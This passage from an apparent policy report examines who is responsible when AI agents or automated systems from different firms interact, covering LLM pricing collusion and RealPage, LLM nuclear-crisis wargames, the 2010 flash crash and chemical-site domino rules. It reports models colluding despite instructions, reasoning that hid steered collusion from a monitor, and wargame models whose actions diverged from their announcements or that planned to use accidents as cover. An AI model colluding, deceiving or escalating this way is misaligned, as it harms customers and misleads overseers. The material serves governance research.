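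The paper reports a test of a small DeepSeek model in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the cartel price was $1.93. Two copies told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.90, although their profits fell. This may partly reflect the small model's limitations, since the more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. But a firm could still present a prompt forbidding collusion as evidence of its intent while its customers paid more.

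The model's written reasoning was no more useful. The researchers altered its internal activations, which moved its behaviour from nearly competitive to strongly collusive. A model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, so an investigator who relied on that reasoning would have missed the change.

### RealPage and shared software

Responsibility is easier to assign when competitors all use one company's software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to American landlords. Renters accused dozens of corporate landlords of using it to fix rents. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee has approved settlements worth about $360 million.

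The landlords and other defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, they agreed to change their business practices, and the court did not decide who was right. The settlements therefore compensate renters without establishing whether the software broke the law. In Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026), a legal expert said the settlements were not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

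The Justice Department brought a separate case in North Carolina. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Several landlords have settled too, including Willow Bridge, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports. Keppo and colleagues say their finding that unequal access to data weakens collusion supports the department's approach. However, their experiment had only two sellers, and it withheld past prices rather than landlords' private records.

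The lawyers in these cases could point to a company, its contracts and a flow of data from competing landlords into one program. Competition lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub. Hartline and colleagues add that American law already forbids a third party from coordinating sellers on an algorithm it knows produces prices above the competitive level.

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that at least two firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*,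 it protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

New York's law applies only to rented homes. It covers software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents or other terms to them. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations can break the law without speaking to another landlord.

These laws would matter to the petrol stations if both owners bought the same program. They would do much less about two programs from different companies that each track the other station's prices. It is less clear what should happen if two vendors build separate pricing assistants on the same language model, since the vendors may not know about each other and the model's developer may not know what the shops using the assistants charge.

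### Who could make the argument

A company such as RealPage could be responsible for the safety case for its shared software. It would have to show that one landlord's private data does not affect the rent the software recommends to another. Its evidence could be records of what data the program reads, along with tests that change one landlord's data and check whether the rent recommended to the other changes. This would still not show that rents are competitive, because the program could learn to match public prices. The company would also need to compare rents in areas where many landlords use its software with rents in areas where few do. It has the data to do this, but it also has a strong reason not to publish an unfavourable result.

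When sellers use independent pricing programs, nobody is responsible for the combined result, but each seller could make an argument about its own prices. Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that measures a seller's "calibrated regret", which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one, if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. The seller's program varies its prices at random so that the auditor can estimate from its records what other prices would have earned.

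At a margin of 10 cents, the north station fails the audit because it could have earned €120 an hour instead of €100 by cutting its price by 2 cents, a regret of €20 an hour. At a margin of 6 cents, it has no regret and passes. The audit holds the south station's price fixed, so the north station cannot justify its high price by arguing that the south station would have matched a cut. Breyer could not see how a court would order a firm to set prices without considering its rivals' reactions, but an auditor can at least measure whether it does.

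A station can pass no matter what its competitor does, so its safety case needs no assumptions about the other program. The separate guarantees also combine to limit margins, at least in simple markets. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that if two sellers of identical goods both have vanishing regret of this kind, their margins fall to at most one price step. The bedding negotiation had no guarantees that combined in this way.

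However, the audit does not require the seller's true costs, and it passes any seller whose prices would make sense at some plausible cost. If the north station sets prices as though petrol cost it 5 cents a litre more than it does, its apparent profit is €50 an hour, and a 2-cent cut would reduce that to €45. The station therefore passes while still charging drivers too much. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that sellers can still pass a refined version of the audit this way. For petrol, a regulator could compare the station's implied costs with its invoices. This would be harder for a hotel room, where much of the cost is shared with the rest of the building.

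Neither owner is likely to volunteer, because if both stations competed down to a margin of 6 cents, each would earn €60 an hour instead of €100. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore proposes that firms be legally required to prove that their agents do not undermine competition before using them. The tests would be secret and change often. They would judge agents by their prices and profits against a variety of competitors, and the results would apply only to a fixed prompt. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a certificate should also fix the information the agent receives and how often it sets prices.

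Even a certified agent may meet a competitor that the tests did not include. Afterwards, a regulator could look for the firm that raised prices or the firm that profited most, but these may be different firms. In the markets that Lee split between Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek charged slightly less and captured 87% of the extra profit each firm would earn in a cartel, compared with Gemini's 59%. If the regulator fined the seller that kept prices high, it would penalize the one that gained less, and if it instead fined the seller that gained more, it would penalize the one with the lower prices.

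An authority can more easily notice the rise if it sees every seller's prices. Germany already collects these prices for petrol, which allowed Assad and colleagues to study them. But the same public data lets each station's software track competitors' prices, so the authority may have to decide whether sellers should see all the data it sees.

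## Simulated nuclear crises between models from different companies

If two nuclear-armed states took advice from AI models in a crisis, nobody could order both to hand over the models' safety cases and check whether the assumptions matched. An authority that collects petrol prices can compare two stations because both are subject to the same law, whereas nuclear-armed states have no regulator above them. The UN Security Council comes closest, but five of the nine nuclear-armed states can veto its decisions.

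Most of the evidence on how models might behave in such a crisis comes from wargames. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues (summarised for policymakers by Stanford HAI, 2024), language models played the leaders of eight countries. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear strikes. Those models are now old. A single model played every country in each game, so the study provides no direct evidence of what happens when different companies' models interact.

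### Twenty-one crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in charge of fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves, including threats, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than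 the model intended. The opponent saw only the result and could not tell that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The share with an actual nuclear strike may be lower, because the count also includes two more extreme steps that are only threats. (The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to something milder, a hint that a side might use nuclear weapons.)

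All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one of them, and in the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. The models sometimes pulled their forces back to where they had started, but none made a concession, even when losing.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
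| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Share of turns in which its action matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model may look safe under one time limit and be dangerous under another. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

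### How the models misread one another

When little was at stake, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of its recent announcements and actions but did not adjust.

GPT-5.2 developed the opposite reputation, and its opponents came to expect restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation on purpose. Either way, accurate evidence of its past behaviour led its opponents to predict wrongly, much like the test records in the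 bedding negotiation.

As with bargaining agents, testing a model only against itself could be misleading. In one scenario, allies were watching to see which side would back down. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for the full 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against Claude instead, the crisis escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and GPT-5.2 lost after 19 turns. These are single games, so they show that the result can change with the opponent but not how often it would.

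### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring probably explains some of the aggression. The more aggressive side gained territory, and neither side was penalized for civilian deaths. A threat to destroy cities counted fully only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could see who gained territory. A model that made concessions would have lost territory, so it is less surprising than Payne suggests that none did.

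In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a game that at first went quite differently from Payne's. They gave models a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the freedom to write moves caused their results to differ from Payne's.

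Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training texts are the cause. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and strategists have written much less about how to accept defeat. Both explanations could be right, since a goal of winning may bring out what a model has learned from those books.

The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked it and seven other models to advise real states in 76 crisis scenarios by choosing from five options. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs under every condition.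 But in that game the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The benchmark's scenarios had no score and no opponent that responded.

Smaller changes also affected what the models did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of the runs in English and in none of those in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five attempts at the same prompt and a non-nuclear one in others. A reviewer who asked each question once could therefore approve a model that would have failed on the next attempt.

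Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an opportunity. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before each move lowered its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random lowered the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

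That conclusion goes too far, because every country in their game used the same model with the same instruction. A real government can instruct only its own model. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained while its opponents were not, and it lost every game.

### The distance from real decisions

None of these experiments put a model in charge of nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes this. The models played roles in invented crises, and no human leader could reject a move, consult another adviser or telephone the enemy. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the King's College results are of limited use for understanding real escalation. Panda and Reddie likewise argue that such games are evidence about models, not about crises that people control.

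However, people may control a crisis and still depend on AI advice. Kahn (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, notes that militaries already use AI systems to support decisions, including the United States in its war against Iran. Kahn asked West Point cadets and members of the public to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them reconsider. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, but a cadet identifying a target is under far less pressure than a president with minutes to decide whether an enemy is bluffing.

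People may have less opportunity to intervene in a cyber conflict. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical case in which two states' cyber agents escalate much as the two firms' security agents did when they kept blocking each other's traffic. Neither agent would need authority over nuclear weapons to start a serious crisis.

### What a state can review on its own

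Governments already have to review some weapons before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

Such a review can examine whether a drone distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but it does not have to examine whether the drone's interactions with an enemy's drone might escalate into a wider conflict, since both could comply with the laws of war at every step. A model that only advises a commander may fall outside the review. States have no duty to publish their findings, so a review gives a rival little reassurance.

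American policy on autonomous weapons comes closer to addressing the problem. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon has to supply those adversaries itself. It could use commercial models from China, as Touchent and Jensen and colleagues did, but it would not know which model the Chinese military had chosen, how it had retrained the model or what instructions it would give the model in a crisis.

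Inspection would be difficult even if a rival agreed to it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show that a model will not escalate. Researchers are developing methods to understand what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts.

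A state might not want to give its rival such proof anyway, for the same reason that a buyer would not reveal how often its agent concedes. League and Dawson expect the side that better understands its adversary's AI to have an advantage.

### What governments have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, commits states to legal reviews, testing, staff training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It is not legally binding, and although more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, China and Russia had not. Its measures cover each state's own systems, and none specifically covers interactions between different states' systems. A government could still treat an escalating exchange with another state's system as one of the unintended consequences it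 has promised to guard against.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made some commitment of this kind.

If governments keep these promises, nobody will give a model the launch authority it had in Payne's games. But the American and Chinese statement did not define human control or provide a way to check it, and it did not cover cyber agents or AI advice. Two presidents could keep the final decision and still go to war because each relied on a model's wrong assessment of the other side.

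SIPRI's essay notes that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents together. It proposes neutral test environments, which bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union or the network of national AI safety institutes could help coordinate. Such testing could work for commercial models and would give every government better evidence about the products that military systems may depend on. But governments are much less likely to submit the versions their armed forces would use in a war.

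### Rules that rivals made for themselves

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced some dangers without a common regulator or much access to each other's systems. In the 1960s, their warships and aircraft often harassed one another, and ships sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other, avoid mock attacks and use agreed signals. It also required each side to give several days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents.

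Neither navy had to show the other its orders or the inside of its ships, because the rules covered behaviour that the other side could see. States could make similar rules for AI. For example, they could agree that automated cyber defences may block an attack but never strike back without a human order, and that no agent may access the computers that warn of nuclear attack. Each government could then argue in its safety case that its system follows the common rules, and assume that its rival's system does too until it saw a breach.

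Other agreements dealt with accidents and misunderstandings. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the two governments set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971, they promised to maintain their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use and to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might start a nuclear war.

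Payne's accident rule shows why such a promise is useful and why it may fail. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and a model could have told its opponent about them in a public statement. Some models instead planned to use an accident as cover for further escalation, or to make themselves look dangerously unpredictable. Telling an opponent that a strike was accidental helps only if the opponent believes it, and the opponent may not believe a model that has lied about earlier moves.

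The comparison with ships is weakest in cyberspace. A warship flies a flag and its captain usually has time to ask for orders, while a cyber agent may act within seconds and its victim may not know who sent it. A hotline would be too slow unless both states' agents also had to stop and wait for a person once an exchange reached an agreed level. A state that followed this rule while its rival ignored it could suffer serious damage during the pause.

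Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for treaties that limit military AI, partly because governments are still working out how they want to use it. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Under such measures, each state would be responsible for the safety case for its own system, and both would have to keep the common rules up to date. Neither could penalise the other for a breach, and either could leave. Even formal treaties have this weakness. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

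## The 2010 flash crash and the duties it placed on traders, exchanges and regulators

Trading firms keep their programs secret from one another, but regulators can inspect and fine the firms, and an exchange can cut them off. In May 2010, the firms' programs helped drive American share prices sharply down and up again in little more than half an hour. Regulators then divided the work of preventing a repeat among trading firms, exchanges and themselves. This division is the most developed example of shared responsibility for competing programs from different companies.

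### Thirty-six minutes in May

Two agencies investigated the crash together. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' joint report of September 2010 at length.

On 6 May, bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

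1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.
2. From 2:41, the high-frequency traders began selling what they had accumulated. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
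3. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.
4. The price of the E-mini steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, changed hands for one cent.
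5. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

The selling program used trading volume to gauge how many buyers there were. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The rule depended on other firms' programs not raising volume in this way, but they did.

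Some of the damage was permanent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but they chose the 60% threshold only afterwards. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price therefore had to accept the loss.

### What the records could not settle

Kirilenko and colleagues had the account numbers for every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change significantly while the price fell. A firm that had tested its program on the previous three days' trading could therefore have predicted the program's behaviour fairly well and still had no warning of the crash.

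The high-frequency traders may still share some of the blame. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. They and the slower market makers, who also buy from sellers and sell to buyers, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

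Five years later, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom at his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders about how many people wanted to sell. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept them at least three price levels from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. On 6 May, it ran for more than two hours before the crash, with nearly $200 million of these orders.

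In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted the agency's allegations, including that he had manipulated the price that day. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received one year's home detention after helping prosecutors with other cases.

In a different paper with the same main title, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) doubt that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined orders as well as completed trades, to the millisecond, and found that large orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They think the unsettled market and the fund company's sale are enough to explain the fall. Sarao also allegedly used the program on more than 400 days, and the market crashed like this on only one of them, which is further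 evidence against the idea that his orders alone caused the crash. But Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to his orders, because they could not see how the programs worked.

They found a second possible explanation for the recovery. During the crash, reports of some share trades arrived later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling these reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so it is unclear whether the pause caused the recovery.

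An investigator with the programs' code might have learned more. The CFTC's proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) would have required traders to keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected strongly. The CFTC (2020) withdrew the proposal, saying that the rules were too prescriptive, might duplicate existing controls and would cost too much for the benefit.

### Who must show what to whom

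The duties that did become law fall on three groups.

| | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firms and brokers | Test programs, limit orders, be able to cancel them, review the controls every year | Their own managers and auditors, then regulators |
| Exchanges | Provide test facilities, limit members' orders, halt trading when prices move too far | Regulators |
| Regulators | Set the rules, collect records, investigate failures | Legislatures and courts |

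The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires a broker that connects customers to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Orders from a customer's badly designed program still have to pass the broker's checks.

European law requires something closer to a safety case. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test a trading program before using it or substantially changing it. The tests must ensure that the program does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in a stressed market and does not contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior managers must approve its release. The firm must also set limits on the program's orders and have a "kill functionality" that can cancel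 all its outstanding orders at once.

Each year, the firm's risk managers write a report on its programs and controls, its internal auditors check the report, and senior managers approve it. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, has a template for firms that follows the regulation article by article. The template makes it harder to forget a requirement, but it could encourage the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

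The firm remains fully responsible even if it buys the software from someone else, and it must know enough about that software to meet its duties. In the terms used for AI agents, European law makes the deployer responsible for arguing that the system is safe and expects it to get what it needs from the developer.

The ban on contributing to disorderly trading is the only part of these tests that directly concerns the combined effect of different firms' programs, and it is the hardest to test. A firm must run this test outside the live market, in its own test environment or one from an exchange or another supplier. It can replay old trades or simulate a crash, but it does not have its competitors' current programs. A separate "conformance" test covers only whether the program communicates properly with the exchange.

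The exchange does not have to fill this gap. It must give members a way to test against disorderly conditions, but *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the European rules for exchanges, explains that a member's declaration that it has tested is a sufficient guarantee. The exchange does not have to check the results or whether the test was adequate. Two firms can therefore file truthful declarations based on incompatible assumptions, as the two developers did in the bedding negotiation, and nobody has to compare them.

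### Limits that do not depend on good behaviour

Exchanges can do better than compare tests, because they can limit the damage whatever the programs do. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets out their duties, and Britain kept the same rules after leaving the EU. According to the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), an exchange must cap the number of orders each member sends per second and have ways to manage sudden price swings. It must also be able to suspend a member, cancel the member's orders and ask how the member controls its trading.

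American stock exchanges introduced "limit-up limit-down" bands in 2013. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can sell for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and regulators count on it to give people time to think.

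Like the card limit on the man's shopping agent, the price band applies whichever program is on the other side. But the band moves with the average price, so a share can still fall a long way in steps. Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, which made it hard for programs to work out what the funds were worth.

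For futures, the CFTC replaced its abandoned proposal with *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, which requires exchanges to have rules and controls against disruption. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (Berkovitz, 2020) describes the principles as imposing duties directly on exchanges and only indirectly on traders. This puts more of the work on exchanges than European law does.

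### Nobody has to argue for the whole market

No firm, exchange or regulator has to show beforehand that all these trading programs are safe together. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets with a nuclear power plant, because both are complex and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. But a stock market, unlike a British reactor, runs without a safety case, and regulators have to find the danger themselves.

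Some public bodies look at the whole financial system. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee must identify threats to financial stability and act on them. The United States has a council of regulators with a similar task. Their warnings can lead to new rules, but nobody has to convince these bodies that trading programs will work safely together before the programs start.

Regulators' records have a related gap. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single database of orders and trades in shares and share options. The database leaves out futures, although the 2010 crash began in the futures market. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* notes that the SEC and the CFTC still write separate rules for markets that move together. After the crash, the two agencies combined their evidence, but each remained responsible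 for its own markets.

### Knight Capital and the sale in Stockholm

The scheme works best when one firm has made a mistake. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital switched on new trading software that a technician had copied to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, which kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

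Investigators easily found the cause because Knight had the servers, the code and the records. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The agency found that Knight had no adequate limit on its total exposure and did not require a second technician to check the installation. It also found that the chief executive's annual certificate was defective, so the duty to certify had not ensured that the necessary controls were in place.

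On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell throughout the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The main Stockholm index briefly fell by about 8%. A warning screen had listed 711 alerts, but the trader could dismiss them without scrolling past the first few lines.

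British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 over an order for which the bank was responsible, but the size of the fall also depended on how many other firms were willing to buy on a British public holiday. Each European exchange sets its own trading halts, and no common halt covers the whole market. A 2024 change to EU law requires exchanges to publish the principles they use to set halts, which makes the limits easier to compare, though they can still differ.

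The rules help much less when no firm has made an obvious mistake. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell sharply and rebounded within 12 minutes. American agencies examined the trading records and found no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of the "new normal" in automated markets. If so, better enforcement against careless firms would prevent another failure like Knight's but might not prevent a repeat of the bond market's swing.

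### What officials expect from AI traders

Regulators have mostly applied these existing duties to AI. But the duties concern each firm's own program, while officials worry mainly about many programs reacting together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, or manipulate prices without its managers intending or noticing it. A month earlier, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, had named reliance on a few outside suppliers as one of the main risks of AI in markets.

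Suppose 100 firms use trading agents based on the same model, and news leads each agent to sell 750 E-minis at once. Together they sell 75,000, as many as the fund company set out to sell in 2010. Each order could be well within its firm's limits, and each firm could honestly report that its agent made only 1% of the sales. The model's developer might be the only party able to notice the agents' similarity beforehand, but the European rules for trading firms place no duty on it.

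The rules on testing are also hard to apply to language models, because the models' answers vary and their developers may update them without notice. A firm could keep to one version and test it many times, but it would still struggle to show that it understands software that even the developer cannot fully explain.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously, though that figure covers the whole financial sector and is now old. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, suggested that year that stress tests could explore how firms' trading models interact. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs urged the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Such a test would bring regulators closer to assessing the market as a whole, and they can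 require regulated firms to take part.

### What exchanges have that other meeting places lack

An exchange knows who its members are. A European firm must always be able to tell which program, trader or client is behind an order, and a member that the exchange suspends cannot easily return under another name. But on an open website, the owner of a banned agent may be able to create a new account within minutes.

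Whether a pause works also depends on whether all trading happens in one place. All E-mini trading happened on the Chicago exchange, so one pause stopped it, but shares traded on many exchanges. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, notes that the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges, and the price reached one cent at 2:47:54. CME Group has an interest in directing attention away from futures, but the times support its point. Today's price bands avoid this problem because they apply to all American share exchanges.

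Shared records helped investigators rule out some explanations, even if they could not agree on one cause. Exchanges also have a simple warning sign, because share prices are public and a sudden fall is easy to measure. Many harms between AI agents would give no such warning. For example, pricing programs can raise petrol prices slowly, without the sudden jump that a price band is designed to stop.

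The power to halt is useful partly because halting a market usually does little harm. An investor can wait five minutes to sell a share, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade afterwards. A pause during a cyberattack can do far more harm, because nobody can get stolen data back.

A large online marketplace could copy much of the scheme by verifying who owns each agent, limiting how many orders an agent can place each minute, keeping records of both sides and suspending agents that misbehave. Agents that negotiate over bedding by email have no marketplace operator to do this, and switching one off would not get the care home its delivery.

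## Neighbouring chemical plants and offshore installations that work together

Two companies can endanger each other even when no exchange or marketplace connects them. A fire at one chemical plant can spread to the plant next door, and an accident on a drilling rig can destroy the gas platform beside it. Operators of many such sites already have to write a safety case or a similar document, so lawmakers have had to decide who must argue that the sites are safe together. Their answer for neighbouring plants on land differs from their answer for installations that work together at sea.

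### Who writes what in a domino group

*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, is the EU's main law on chemical accidents. Article 9, on "domino effects", requires national authorities to identify sites where a major accident could be more likely or more serious because of where they are, how close together they are and what they store. The operators must then exchange enough information for each to take account of the overall hazard.

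Britain's version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, calls these sites a domino group. The authority for most sites is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) working with an environmental agency, as HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains. The authority can identify groups from operators' notifications and safety reports, planning records and inspections. It must give each operator the names and addresses of the others in its group, and anything else it knows about dangers in the surrounding area.

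Suppose a fuel depot, a fertiliser store and a paint factory share an industrial estate. The depot and the store hold enough dangerous material to count as "upper tier" sites, while the factory holds less and is "lower tier".

| Document | Who writes it |
|---|---|
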